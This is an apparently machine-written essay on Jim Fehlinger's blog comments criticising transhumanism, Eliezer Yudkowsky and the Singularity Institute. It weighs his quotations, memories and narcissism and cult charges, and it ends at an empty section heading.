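# Jim Fehlinger's comments on transhumanism and the Singularity Institute at Amor Mundi

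## Fehlinger, Carrico's blog and the surviving record

Jim Fehlinger is a former participant in the Extropians mailing list who became a persistent critic of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. He posted his criticisms in the comments of Amor Mundi, the rhetorician Dale Carrico's blog on technology and democratic politics, from at least October 2007 until the turn of 2016. Many of them concern the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence (AI), and the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. Fehlinger's criticisms are scattered across Carrico's threads, much of the material in quotation and some of it unsigned.

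### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

The Extropians were a group of technological enthusiasts centred in California. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel 2000), the philosopher Max More co-edited the first issue of their magazine in 1988, with a print run of fifty copies, and the email list followed in 1991. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew some of them, thought their politics set them apart. The vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and Extropian doctrine explicitly ruled out socialist members.

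Goertzel counted Yudkowsky among the more interesting of the young Extropians. While others worked on life extension or robotics, Yudkowsky concentrated on the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence first exceeds human intelligence. He proposed to reach it with a "seed AI", a modestly intelligent program that could repeatedly rewrite its own code to make itself smarter. People who expected such an AI to transform the world and wanted to help bring it about safely called themselves Singularitarians, and the Singularity Institute grew out of discussions on Yudkowsky's Singularitarian mailing list. In the early 2000s the discussions continued on another list, SL4. LessWrong, the community blog on rationality that grew from his later posts, opened in 2009, and the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Fehlinger's comments date mostly from years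 when few outsiders had heard of any of this. By 2025, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), a hostile New Statesman article, described Yudkowsky as a key figure in the intellectual underpinnings of the AI industry.

In March 2001 Fehlinger joined a list discussion of an attack on extropian ideas written in badly broken English. One member had called analysing the attack an exercise in silliness, and the science fiction writer Damien Broderick had then rewritten the attack sympathetically in good prose. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: The most compelling argument against extropian ideas*, praised the rewriting. He added that it was a pity that most people, "myself included", would probably mock the English and ignore a message they could still have recovered. This one short post commits him to no doctrine, but it shows that he took part in the list's discussions, was on easy terms with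 the regulars and was willing to hear a case against the group.

In those years he also drew on the work of the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman to argue against symbolic AI, which tries to build intelligence out of explicit rules and symbols. Edelman held that brains develop through selection among groups of neurons and do not work like computers running a program. Edelman does not come up in a long argument about AI on Carrico's blog in October 2007, in which one of the two main participants is almost certainly Fehlinger. The authorities cited there are Bertrand Russell, William James and writers on gurus and narcissism.

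### Carrico's four charges

Carrico came to the subject from the humanities. He trained in analytic philosophy before taking a PhD in rhetoric, and he named his blog Amor Mundi ("love of the world") after the personal motto of the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Carrico (2009) described himself as a teacher of aesthetic and political theory who nonetheless championed consensus science and more public money for research. His style is dense and often abusive. The endorsements Carrico (2015) displayed on the blog include one from the novelist Bruce Sterling: "Pretty breathless, but I guess it had to be said."

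Carrico criticized what he called superlative technology discourse, meaning talk that turns real technical prospects into promises of superintelligence, immortality or limitless abundance. In *A Superlative Schema*, Carrico (2007) argued that such talk gets its emotional force from theology. In his account, God's omniscience becomes superintelligence, omnipotence becomes superhuman capacities (above all, very long life), and perfect benevolence becomes superabundance. He held that any real content in these promises comes from the more ordinary work of science, healthcare, public investment and private enterprise. Anne Corwin, a commenter who said she applied the word "transhumanist" to herself in an offhand manner, pointed out that longevity is a poor match for omnipotence, since a truck can still crush a person who has lived for centuries. Carrico granted that he was tracing correlations,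 not strict parallels.

Carrico makes the political side of his critique in a post that responds almost line by line to a journalist's report from a transhumanist conference in Chicago. He brings four charges against transhumanists. The first is separatism, because people who build an identity around a particular imagined future become alienated from everyone else. The second is technocratic elitism, the habit of leaving decisions about technology to self-appointed experts, which devalues democratic deliberation. The third is the belief that technical capacities accumulate by themselves, whatever society does, which makes change look like a single path that an elite may set for everyone else. The fourth, hostility to politics, follows from the third, because people who expect technical capacities to grow until nobody needs to bargain over who gets what have little reason to care about that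 bargaining. Carrico concluded that the four together work against democracy even among transhumanists with progressive politics, one of whom had indignantly assured him that he voted for John Kerry.

Asked at the conference whether society would allow transhumanism and AI to occur, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that he did not recall a vote on whether there would be an internet. Carrico considered this reply contemptuous of democratic process and also false, since voters had elected the people who made the appointments and released the research money. A commenter whom Carrico addresses as Michael, evidently the Singularitarian Michael Anissimov, answered that the internet as such had been inevitable and that only its details were open to activism. Carrico rightly called this a crux. He replied that "it's specifics all the way down," denying that any big picture exists apart from the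 details.

Anissimov had a better objection, that the political convenience of a threat has no bearing on its probability. He imagined Carrico at the first atomic test, explaining that the bomb could not work because it would give comfort to neoconservatives. The bomb then goes off, obeying "the laws of physics, not the laws of rhetoric." Carrico replied that he was examining how people frame a threat and whom the framing serves, and that he had never proposed to ignore real dangers. That adequately defends the four charges. But he also said that nuclear weapons exist and "Robot Gods" don't, which is a judgement about the technology that none of the four charges supports. Carrico (2016) held to that judgement in *Minsky Thensky*, maintaining in January 2016 that AI had never arrived and that only the promises and threats were everywhere.

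Transhumanism was a small movement, whose main association had almost 5,000 members by the journalist's count. In a statement reprinted in P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, Carrico said he spent years on it because the extreme case shows in distilled form what is wrong with mainstream talk about development. One of his examples was talk of "existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future), which he thought diverted public deliberation towards corporate and military projects. A writer for The New Atlantis, also a critic of transhumanism, called one of Carrico's rants "pretty much spot-on" but objected to his habitual label "Robot Cultists". The writer argued that most transhumanists care more about biological enhancement than about robots, that the comparison with cults is mostly wrong, and that repeating the label made Carrico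 sound as insular as his targets.

### Where Fehlinger differs

Fehlinger agreed with most of this but emphasized different points. The difference is clearest in the Chicago thread, where Corwin suggested that Carrico might be mistaking awkwardness for elitism. She wrote that transhumanism was "basically a kind of Nerd Clique", made up of people who had grown up with nobody to talk to about lasers and robots and had invented their own vocabulary. She also suspected that his remarks about would-be gurus were exaggerated for effect.

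Fehlinger answered, "Yes, he means it. Yes, **we** mean it." He referred her to a journal article on malignant narcissism in tyrants and quoted long passages from Barbara Oakley's book *Evil Genes* on how decent people fail to recognise ruthless ones. He adopted his sense of "guru" from Joel Kramer and Diana Alstad's *The Guru Papers*: a leader whom followers treat as infallible and do not challenge. He declined to name the transhumanists he had in mind because he thought it dangerous to accuse particular people.

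Carrico agreed that he meant the word "cult" literally of some transhumanists, but he spent most of his reply explaining what he meant by elitism: experts taking decisions away from the people affected, and rhetoric that benefits established powers, often unintentionally. Because his charge doesn't depend on intent, it could be true of a movement made up entirely of kind and modest people, whereas Fehlinger's requires a leader with a certain character and followers who cannot see it. Establishing either of those takes acquaintance with the people, or at least a long record of how they behaved, and a movement's manifestos are a poor substitute.

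Fehlinger and Carrico did not always keep to the same roles. In March 2012 Carrico wrote that transhumanists rail against phantom armies of "luddites" blocking their way, and Fehlinger proposed adding "and non-libertarians (especially Democrats)". This time Fehlinger made the blunt political point and Carrico complicated it. Carrico (2012) found the case "cut and dried" for the Extropians, with their slogan of no death and no taxes, but thought it trickier for futurists from the liberal or socialist left. He faulted them for saying things the right could so easily appropriate.

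### The form of the comments

Carrico calls his comment section the Moot, and Fehlinger's comments there are typically long and consist largely of quotations. His first comment under Carrico's schema, in October 2007, is an extreme case because it contains no sentence of his own. He copies a few lines from the post about human finitude and adds four extracts: William James on the "sick soul", Broderick telling the Extropians that anything made of parts can break, an elf in Tolkien explaining that even elves must finally perish, and Olaf Stapledon on galactic minds running out of time. The extracts are well chosen, and all bear on Carrico's point that no technology will abolish limits, but a reader has to guess how far Fehlinger shared, for example, James's gloom. The same problem arises when he quotes books on tyrants and narcissists, where a passage about Hitler may appear next to a discussion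 of AI enthusiasts with only a line or two to connect them.

He also wrote at length in his own voice. Later in the same thread, he describes how Singularitarian thinking about AI changed over ten years and how his own response went from attraction to scorn. He then quotes an essay by the blogger Michael Prescott, which uses the furious notes Ayn Rand wrote in the margins of her books to show why one should read opponents with provisional sympathy. Fehlinger had expressed the same idea in his 2001 list post, though by the time of this thread he admitted to "outright scorn".

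Carrico often turned comments into posts. During the October 2007 argument about AI, he explained that when a discussion grew long before he could join it, he was likely to answer in a post rather than in the comments. He did this with opponents' comments too. He built *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (Carrico, 2007) on a remark by Anissimov, whom he called "Friend of Blog". He gave Fehlinger the same title, so the phrase does not imply agreement.

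Carrico borrowed little from Fehlinger. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (Carrico, 2008), dated 11 January, quotes a few sentences in which Fehlinger says that "hard-core" futurists had begun to dismiss science fiction as an irrational guide to the future, and that the same people had held the opposite view ten years earlier. The explanations that follow, about disappointed fans and futurists who compete with novelists for readers, are Carrico's own. In 2012 he borrowed a single phrase. On 1 January 2016 he credited "my friend Jim Fehlinger" with drawing attention, the day before, to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky praising wealthy technology investors, but the commentary is all Carrico's. No guest post under Fehlinger's name has been found, nor any later comment by him.

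### Who wrote what

Some surviving copies of Amor Mundi threads have lost the commenters' names. The names survive under the schema post, where Fehlinger appears as "jimf" and another commenter addresses him as "James". Carrico used his full name in 2008 and 2016, which connects the handle to Fehlinger. Where the names are missing, replies sometimes identify him. The comment to Corwin about tyrants is unsigned in the surviving copy, but Carrico quotes from it under the words "Jim wrote". Elsewhere, a later commenter reproduced a passage with the line "posted by jfehlinger" still attached.

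The October 2007 argument about AI, in which his opponent went by "Utilitarian", has neither kind of support. The evidence that Fehlinger wrote the unsigned comments is circumstantial but strong. A signed comment of 26 October under the schema post also answers "Utilitarian", quotes the same *Guru Papers*, and mentions an AI enthusiast named Michael Wilson "before he saw the light"; the unsigned comments tell Wilson's story and say that he "had seen the light". Two people might have read the same book, but they are much less likely to have used the same anecdote and phrase against the same opponent in the same month. Still, either Fehlinger or his opponent could have written the line asking whether Carrico minds the "voluminous comments" with which the writer has been "cluttering the MundiMoot".

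A comment in the January 2008 thread is also attributed to Fehlinger by inference. The commenter recalls being swept along by one of Yudkowsky's essays in 1997, which agrees with Fehlinger's signed account of October 2007, where he dates his early enthusiasm to ten years before. The four comments under one of Carrico's December 2015 posts contain long extracts from the *New York Times* on party politics and Donald Trump. They are unsigned and no reply names the commenter, and a taste for long quotation is too little evidence to attribute them to anyone.

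## Memories and archived posts as evidence

In January 2008, in the thread under Carrico's post on future fatigue, Fehlinger explained how he had come to think so little of Yudkowsky's ideas. A later commenter copied part of this comment with Fehlinger's handle attached, so its authorship is fairly secure. Fehlinger wrote that he was surprised by how strongly Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* swept him along in 1997, although even then he glimpsed things in it that he disliked about its author. By the time *Coding a Transhuman AI* came out, in 2000 or 2001, he had concluded that the ideas were "a pastiche of half-baked fragments" held together by a hectoring tone.

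### Two texts read and two skipped

The essay that drew Fehlinger in rests on a short calculation. Yudkowsky, who was seventeen when he wrote it, supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and asked what would happen once the researchers were programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they would work twice as fast, so the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, within which speed would grow without limit. The calculation doesn't explain how anyone would build the first such researcher. Yudkowsky tried to answer that in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long design document for a seed AI, but by then Fehlinger had lost his enthusiasm.

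In October 2007, Fehlinger had already mentioned reading the design document and dated it to 2001. He recalled the name Yudkowsky had given his AI, which Fehlinger thought was meant seriously and "Utilitarian" took as a joke. The two recollections are compatible, but neither identifies a borrowed idea or an incoherent passage, and a charge of pastiche needs at least one of these.

Yudkowsky himself lends the charge some support. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they really would have done, "insofar as they were coherent enough" for the question to make sense. Those proposals were earlier than the ones Fehlinger had read, but Yudkowsky also said that he had gone six years without updating his views, and the design document dates from those years.

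Fehlinger said he had not bothered with the later work on Friendly AI or Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* runs to more than 270 pages, over forty of them glossary, and sets out how a self-improving AI could acquire good motives and keep them. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, the AI first absorbs the principles behind its programmers' moral judgements, which Yudkowsky called their "shaper network". It then removes circular reasoning and accidental influences until it converges on "normative altruism", while injunctions reduce the chance of catastrophe. Goertzel, then at the AI company Webmind, endorsed the book as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Fehlinger said he respected Goertzel more than some of the other AI enthusiasts on SL4, so the endorsement gave him some reason to look at the book.

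In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the part of the theory that specifies what a Friendly AI should aim at. He proposed, roughly, that it should aim at whatever humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He joked that the text would be valid until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days. When a list member complained that the idea was confusing, Yudkowsky agreed that his wording was confusing. He explained that the AI would be a process that "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition", his term at the time, rather than one that consulted collective volition as data. Working out what people would want would therefore be part of what the AI was.

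Skipping these two works weakened Fehlinger's criticism more than he acknowledged. He described his verdict on the design document as the impression of a more or less educated layman who was not qualified to review papers on AI, and it can stand as that. But in the same comment he called Yudkowsky "laughably unqualified" in ethics and pointed to his attempts to define friendliness, which are what the two skipped works contain. He knew something of those attempts from the mailing lists, which is enough to form a suspicion but rather little for a verdict on somebody's moral philosophy. FrF, the commenter who had recommended *Creating Friendly AI* to him, admitted to not having read it either. Carrico had read it and granted that Yudkowsky's opinions were detailed, but thought the fundamentals were too weak for the details to be worth attention.

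Fehlinger's account compares well with the thread's other testimony from a former enthusiast. That commenter boasted of having far surpassed Yudkowsky, and Carrico remarked that "People in Robot Cult Rehab" were as annoying as those still inside. The commenter apologized, then returned to accuse Yudkowsky of overhauling his theories every couple of months. Fehlinger did not present himself as anyone's rival, and he admitted to having been carried away, which he would have had less reason to do if he were inventing a history for effect.

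### The claim of complete altruism

Readers can check quotations from an archive, unlike memories. In October 2007, when "Utilitarian" said he had in mind more substantive statements than the name of an AI, Fehlinger quoted an exchange from SL4 in January 2002. Goertzel had written that anyone's motives are a mixture of the altruistic and the individualistic, "yes, even yours". Yudkowsky answered, "Sorry, not mine." He said he understood how large a claim this was, and invited Goertzel to name any time in the past year when Yudkowsky had acted from a non-altruistic motive.

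Goertzel objected that the human mind has an immense capacity for self-delusion, so a person can sincerely believe himself wholly altruistic and be wrong. He suspected that Yudkowsky took a certain pleasure in being more altruistic than other people, which would mean his altruism partly served his ego. If Yudkowsky thought he felt no such pleasure, Goertzel asked, how could he know that he did not feel it unconsciously?

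Yudkowsky replied that this was "very simple stuff". He said he took pleasure in exercising his skills but not in outdoing others. He admitted that he knew his own mind incompletely, but said he had practice at examining it and a feel for where the gaps were. It had taken him a couple of years to clean up the major emotions, and another couple before he could admit to himself that he had succeeded. He concluded that, whatever qualifiers were added, he was still "a complete strategic altruist". Goertzel answered that the simple traps are the hardest to avoid, and dropped the subject.

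Goertzel had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky was relying on his skill at self-examination to show that its results were right, but the errors Goertzel had in mind would feel like success to the person making them. The demand for a counterexample didn't help, because an observer can see what a person does but has to guess why. Yudkowsky also weakened his claim without saying so. He had first denied that anything he did in the past year had a selfish motive. "Strategic" altruism sounds like a claim about the purpose of his plans, which leaves room for the pleasure he admitted taking in his skills.

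Other posts show that this was not an isolated lapse. In December 1996 Yudkowsky told the Extropians, "The only reason I'm still here is to serve humanity." In 1999 he wrote that thinking is easier without an emotional attachment to particular outcomes, and supposed that this might be what people call Zen, in which he had no training. The 1996 post seems to conflict with his 2002 account, in which he worked patiently for years before he dared to say such a thing openly. But serving humanity is a purpose, and a person can announce a purpose long before claiming to have no other motives. Fehlinger did not use either post, though the first would have helped his case.

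Fehlinger seems to have quoted fairly. He left in both Yudkowsky's long defence and Goertzel's remark that the topic was silly, and he appears to mark his omissions with spaced dots. The quotations here follow his copy. He gave the archive numbers of the five messages (2638, 2639, 2640, 2646 and 2649), though the links no longer worked. The gaps in the numbers mean that seven other messages reached the list in between. Fehlinger did not say whether these were about something else or came from other members taking sides.

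"Utilitarian" did not dispute the evidence. He called the combination of extreme ability, altruism and freedom from bias that Yudkowsky claimed for himself "among Yudkowsky's most suspect claims". The exchange shows that at twenty-two Yudkowsky was remarkably confident in his self-knowledge and willing to defend it in public. Fehlinger wanted it to show more, and followed it with a long extract from *The Guru Papers* on leaders who believe themselves beyond self-delusion. But in the same exchange, a list regular also contradicted the supposed guru three times in two days.

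### Guarantees for a machine that rewrites itself

Fehlinger posted his other extract, from May 2004, under the words "Quote without comment". It comes from an argument between three people. Michael Wilson, then a frequent poster on SL4, began by arguing that an AI's designer should define a class of desirable states and make it theoretically impossible for the system to leave them, though he thought this "hideously difficult".

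Goertzel suspected, though he said he did not know, that a highly intelligent system that modifies itself could not be guaranteed to stay within bounds. He thought any sufficiently intelligent system would have some chance above zero of reaching every state its hardware permits, a state being roughly everything the machine's memory holds at a given moment. Designers would then have to work with probabilities instead of guarantees. The worry is natural because a program that can rewrite its own rules might also rewrite the ones keeping it within bounds.

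Yudkowsky disagreed. He replied that an intelligent system chooses between futures, so the more intelligent it is, the more reliably it should bring about the outcomes it prefers. "Why should high intelligence add entropy?" he asked, meaning disorder or unpredictability. Yudkowsky said that, on Goertzel's view, if he became smart enough he would have to fear deciding to turn himself into a pumpkin, and would be too smart to do anything about the fear.

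The pumpkin example refutes the idea that a mind becomes erratic just by becoming clever, but not Goertzel's claim, which requires only a nonzero chance that the AI will leave the permitted states. A hardware fault, a flaw in the designers' proof, or a rewrite whose effect on its goals the AI misjudged could make it leave those states without wanting to. But Goertzel also stated his claim too strongly. Programmers can prove that some simple programs will never enter certain states as long as the hardware works, and he gave no reason why the same couldn't be true of an intelligent program.

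Both men had been thinking about this for some time. Goertzel (2002) argued that the morality of AI programs would become a serious issue once they matched human intelligence and acted on their own. In February 2004 Goertzel, signing himself "Ben G" on the list, called the Friendly AI ethic "reasonably good" but thought it would not keep an AI's values stable through repeated self-modification unless the AI was also grounded in broader principles and able to evaluate rival ethical systems. That same month Yudkowsky discussed an AI whose parts were so far apart that they ran millions of steps without contact, and would say only that this did not "obviously introduce insoluble stability problems". Goertzel (2008) returned to the question of how self-modifying systems might preserve their goals. He warned readers that he had not answered it and that his equations proved nothing.

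Fehlinger's extract came soon after a passage from William James about people who insist that the world must and shall be saved and people content to believe that it may be. Wilson's demand for an impossibility proof resembles the first attitude. Earlier in the thread, Fehlinger had said that no one inside the movement was analysing the substance truly impartially, "because of the cultism". None of the three was disinterested, but they were analysing the substance, and Goertzel was telling the other two that their standard of safety might be unattainable.

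### "Last Christmas"

Fehlinger told the story about Wilson from memory. "Utilitarian" had asked him which technological projections he found "extremely, extremely dubious", and what number he would put on that phrase. Fehlinger replied that in 2004 Wilson had reproached himself on SL4 for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI, and had promised to be more careful now that he had seen the light. Fehlinger told "Utilitarian" to look up the post if he needed the exact words. As Fehlinger remembered it, Wilson did not seem to be joking and nobody on the list seemed to find the remark outrageous. Fehlinger inferred that the members believed a lone amateur might produce an AI by accident over the Christmas holidays, and he put the probability of that at "a fat zero".

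The zero applies only to that accident, not to AI in general. "Utilitarian" immediately agreed that the probability was of course approaching zero. He doubted that any project without extraordinary human resources could build an AI, given how often very talented computer scientists had failed. He put more faith in a serious non-profit effort, and in published research that might lead later corporate or military projects to take safety into account.

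The setting of the story is accurate. Fehlinger's own extract shows that Wilson was active on SL4 in May 2004, and that October Wilson discussed an essay on human evolution by the philosopher Nick Bostrom there. Similar confessions were also known in the circle. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky described an unnamed AI enthusiast who, once persuaded that he had to consider Friendly AI, lamented that he had almost destroyed the world through carelessness. Nothing identifies this man as Wilson. Yudkowsky thought that in his own case such words "would have been too prideful", because they would have flattered his ego when it should have been humbled. But he thought it equally wrong to console himself that he had had no code to run. He objected to the vanity and did not call the danger absurd, which gives some support to Fehlinger's sense of the group's mood.

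The beliefs of the list's other readers are much harder to infer from their silence. According to Maisonneuve (2010), SL4 had a small base of subscribers, and Yudkowsky's worrying, "or at least its rhetoric", had spread to his associates, so a confession that sounded startling to outsiders may have been ordinary talk there. Silence on a mailing list is also weak evidence of agreement. In June 2000 Yudkowsky complained to the Extropians that a physical tribe can snort or wander off when somebody talks nonsense, whereas people on an email list may be "too polite to chime in". He then called one member an idiot and declared the argument over. His own silence about Wilson's post, if he was silent, would therefore be slightly stronger evidence than anyone else's.

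The members also joked about disaster. In October 2003 Yudkowsky (2003) posted *HUMOR: Friendly AI Critical Failure Table*, an addition to the rules of a role-playing game, which he said helped to illustrate some key strategic points. The rules, reproduced in a later LessWrong post, *Humor: GURPS Friendly AI*, rate ordinary AI as "Hard", seed AI as "Very Hard" and Friendly AI as "Ridiculously Hard". A player who fails at ordinary AI loses, on average, three and a half years and $1.4 million. Only a critical success gives the player a chance of stumbling into seed AI, and that roll carries a heavy penalty. The idea of an accidental AI was therefore familiar on the list, but Yudkowsky, who Fehlinger thought set the list's tone, had written rules that made it very unlikely.

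People could also approve of Wilson's remorse without thinking the accident likely. In April 2002 Yudkowsky had argued that it hardly matters to an altruist whether the Singularity is 95% or 5% likely. He thought the important question was whether one person's efforts could raise that probability by a thousandth of a percentage point, which he equated with about 60,000 lives. A reader who reasoned this way could put the chance of a Christmas catastrophe very close to Fehlinger's fat zero and still be glad that Wilson had stopped.

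## Comparisons with gurus, Ayn Rand and science fiction

Fehlinger used archived posts to show what Yudkowsky's circle had written, and books about other people to explain why. His explanation was usually narcissism. He told Corwin that some people with "obvious" signs of narcissistic personality disorder had seized on the Singularity to gather followers. He thought the leaders' narcissism and the followers' belief made rational discussion of AI impossible within their closed circle. If he was right, an outsider could disregard the circle's conclusions about AI without examining its arguments, but four books and websites are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

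### The sources on gurus and narcissists

*The Guru Papers* is a polemic against authoritarian power by Kramer and Alstad, who had once taken an interest in Eastern teachers themselves. They argue that a teacher who claims to be beyond self-delusion is also claiming that he will never be deluded, since nobody would follow a guru who might be deluded tomorrow. He can answer any evidence against him by saying that ordinary people are not competent to judge. He therefore can't learn, because learning requires being open to correction. They call this a "feedback-proof system".

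The passage partly fits Yudkowsky's 2002 claim to complete altruism, which Fehlinger had just quoted. But Kramer and Alstad say that gurus avoid one another, because their disciples watch every meeting to see who comes out best. Yudkowsky did not avoid Goertzel, who had his own AI project, argued with him in front of the whole list, and later became the Singularity Institute's director of research.

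The psychiatrist Anthony Storr had clinical experience that Kramer and Alstad lacked. His *Feet of Clay* contains biographical studies of Freud, Jung and Ignatius of Loyola as well as Jim Jones and David Koresh, so a resemblance to Storr's gurus is weak evidence of how dangerous somebody is.

*Evil Genes*, by the engineering professor Barbara Oakley, mixes popular science with family memoir. Oakley divides nice people into those whom a "successfully sinister" person has hurt and those who have been luckier and often can't believe that such people exist. Fehlinger quoted this to Corwin when she suspected Carrico of exaggerating. The argument is risky because it lets people dismiss doubt as naivety. Corwin replied that she had known a genuine sociopath, and also a colleague who had tried to make her accept him as her "master", but she still distrusted armchair psychology.

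Joanna Ashmun's web pages on narcissistic personality disorder draw on her dealings with people she considered narcissists. Fehlinger cited the pages after "Utilitarian" argued that critics could accuse the leading Singularitarians of bias but not of lacking ability. Ashmun says even very intelligent narcissists reason badly, because without empathy they miss the context that gives words their meaning. Her descriptions are vivid, but she offers no data, and a reader can't tell how she decided who was a narcissist.

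The only figure in this part of Fehlinger's case comes from Mike Darwin, who had run an organisation for cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. In the 1990s Darwin wrote that about half the cryonicists he had met fitted the definition of the disorder in the DSM, the American psychiatric manual. He knew many cryonicists but had not examined them, and anyone who runs an organisation is likely to remember the members who made trouble. The DSM required at least five of nine listed traits, in a lasting pattern. Darwin's own list included renaming oneself "Tom Terrific" and believing that Ayn Rand's heroes could exist, neither of which is among the nine. He also quarrelled with cryonics organisations, accusing them in a 2011 essay, which a commenter quoted at The New Atlantis, of purging people who would not share their utopian view of the future.

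Fehlinger admitted that Darwin was describing cryonicists, but expected "Utilitarian" to acknowledge "the correlation". "Utilitarian" agreed that narcissistic traits were over-represented among transhumanists, but thought they were rarer among people worried about the dangers of AI, excluding those trying to build it. He said many of these people had come from work on global poverty, ethics or climate change, and some gave money anonymously. His account, like Darwin's, is an impression of acquaintances and deserves no more weight.

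When "Utilitarian" asked for names, Fehlinger refused because of the risk of a libel suit, and added that "Utilitarian" could probably guess. The caution is understandable, but it meant nobody could answer the accusation. Even with names, public writing would be a poor basis for a diagnosis. It shows people on subjects they have chosen, often in the middle of an argument, and a clinician would need to know how they behave elsewhere and what else might explain their behaviour. Fehlinger himself told Corwin that it takes an expert to distinguish narcissism from mania or Asperger's, that he had no training, and that even a psychiatrist would breach professional ethics by diagnosing public figures from a distance. He thought a layman could still recognise that somebody was "off". Corwin, who is autistic and campaigned for autistic people's rights, had seen opponents dismiss what campaigners like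 her said by calling them delusional or histrionic.

### "Elisson"

Fehlinger soon gave an example that made guessing easy. When he read *Coding a Transhuman AI* in 2001, he had found that Yudkowsky called his proposed AI Elisson, "without winking", and took the name to mean "Eli's Son". He joked that a man who couldn't be the Son of God could outdo the Christians by being His father. "Utilitarian" replied that the name was a joke and that Yudkowsky was capable of self-deprecating satire. Fehlinger answered with another passage from Ashmun, who says that narcissists don't understand jokes and don't make them, apart from sarcasm and "the lamest puns". She adds that she had more than once taken something for a put-on and found that the narcissist meant it.

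After that answer, nothing about the name could count against the diagnosis. If Yudkowsky meant it seriously, he was being grandiose. If it looks like a joke, Ashmun's rule implies that he meant it seriously. If it is undeniably a pun, the rule has an exception for bad puns. But the rule applies only to narcissists, and the name was supposed to help decide whether Yudkowsky was one. Fehlinger could have used Ashmun's description as a test by asking whether Yudkowsky joked about himself elsewhere.

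Yudkowsky (1998) announced an early version of *Coding A Transhuman AI* under several alternative titles, including "Applied Theology 101" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". Since he called his own work applied theology, he had probably noticed the religious overtones of creating a god.

Fehlinger may still have remembered the tone correctly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) uses Elisson as an ordinary project name, with no explanation or sign of amusement. In the plan's table of contents, which Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians, the name appears between "Ubiquitous AI" and "Transcendence". People sometimes choose a name as a joke and then use it in earnest, so Fehlinger and "Utilitarian" could both have been right.

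The plan is better evidence of grandiosity than the name. Yudkowsky wanted the project finished by 2010, preferably by 2005, and wrote that after its success the world's 150,000 deaths a day would come to "a screeching halt". Yet he was "extremely reluctant" to act as founder of the institute he was proposing. He said he lacked the personality for it and asked readers to suggest someone else. He was clearly ambitious, but that doesn't amount to a personality disorder.

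### The cult charge

The charge that Singularitarians were a cult does not depend on a diagnosis of any leader, since followers can treat a leader as infallible whatever his personality, but it does require a definite group. "Utilitarian" listed nine prominent figures, including Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and said he would find it very difficult to identify a single guru among people who criticized one another so much. He granted that Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky had some uncritical fans. This is a good defence of the movement as a whole, but a weaker one of the circle around the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was the obvious candidate for guru. Fehlinger never settled whether he was accusing the movement or the circle.

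Fehlinger was also quick to see signs of devotion in what his opponents wrote. "Utilitarian" said that the institute had a substantial chance of success only if it became a nucleus for much of "the world's best relevant brainpower". Fehlinger asked whether he realised "how much like cultspeak this sounds". But Fehlinger had replaced the end of the sentence with dots. In the part he cut, "Utilitarian" had said that Yudkowsky's own later contributions would then be relatively unimportant. "Utilitarian" explained that he didn't think anyone at the institute was indispensable. If he came to think less of them, he would look elsewhere, perhaps to endowing university posts in machine ethics.

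Corwin's "nerd clique" explanation accounts for much of what looked cultish from outside, including the private vocabulary, but not for the hostility to critics. A former SL4 member told her that Wilson had greeted him there as a "famous crack-pot" and that Yudkowsky later got him banned from transhumanist lists. The former member said that by then he had begun to answer abuse with abuse. Goertzel disagreed politely and stayed, which suggests that the list was rude but not closed to dissent.

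A writer at The New Atlantis objected to Carrico's term "Robot Cultists" because transhumanists care more about biological enhancement than about robots. A commenter disagreed, saying he thought they were counting on AI to deliver everything else, from reviving frozen bodies to uploading minds: "Without it, the party is over." A cryonicist answered that he considered AI a delusion and did not need it. The first commenter conceded that the transhumanist mainstream did not include everybody, remarking that it might well regard the cryonicist as a heretic.

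LessWrong members used published checklists to try to settle whether their community was a cult. One commenter claimed that transhumanism and Singularitarianism fitted none of the lists on Wikipedia. Another responded by applying two of those lists, by Eileen Barker and Shirley Harrison, and concluded that LessWrong was probably a cult by either one. He pointed out that members had signed up for cryonics on Yudkowsky's advice, and that regulars told anyone who disagreed to read Yudkowsky's very long series of essays.

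A defender of the site went through the same lists. He thought two to four of Barker's six criteria applied, only one of them strongly, and two to six of Harrison's, none strongly. He believed most members had not signed up for cryonics, and said others had responded well to arguments against it. He also offered to give $50 to charity if the institute turned out to be paying Yudkowsky far more than similar non-profits paid their researchers. Somebody found the tax form, which listed Yudkowsky's 2008 pay as $88,610, but compared it only with the median income in his town.

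The two commenters reached opposite verdicts because they disagreed about how strongly each criterion applied and how many had to apply. Kramer and Alstad's definition is easier to apply. Another member remarked that cults can have critics, but a group whose members publish the case against their founder on his own site does not treat him as unchallengeable.

Yudkowsky has become more prominent since "Utilitarian" wrote. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that the AI safety community has no single unifying text but "does have a central figure", Yudkowsky. They are not neutral, because they were answering critics who said their work would destroy the world. Calling Yudkowsky a central figure also does not imply that he is infallible.

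Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, asked the philosopher Émile Torres whether LessWrong was a cult. Torres saw a "charismatic leader aspect" and cited posts lavishly praising Yudkowsky, including a line that ranks him with Plato and Kant. That line comes from a list of joke "facts" like those about Chuck Norris, so quoting it as evidence of devotion raises the same difficulty as with Elisson.

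### Rand, Dianetics and machine minds

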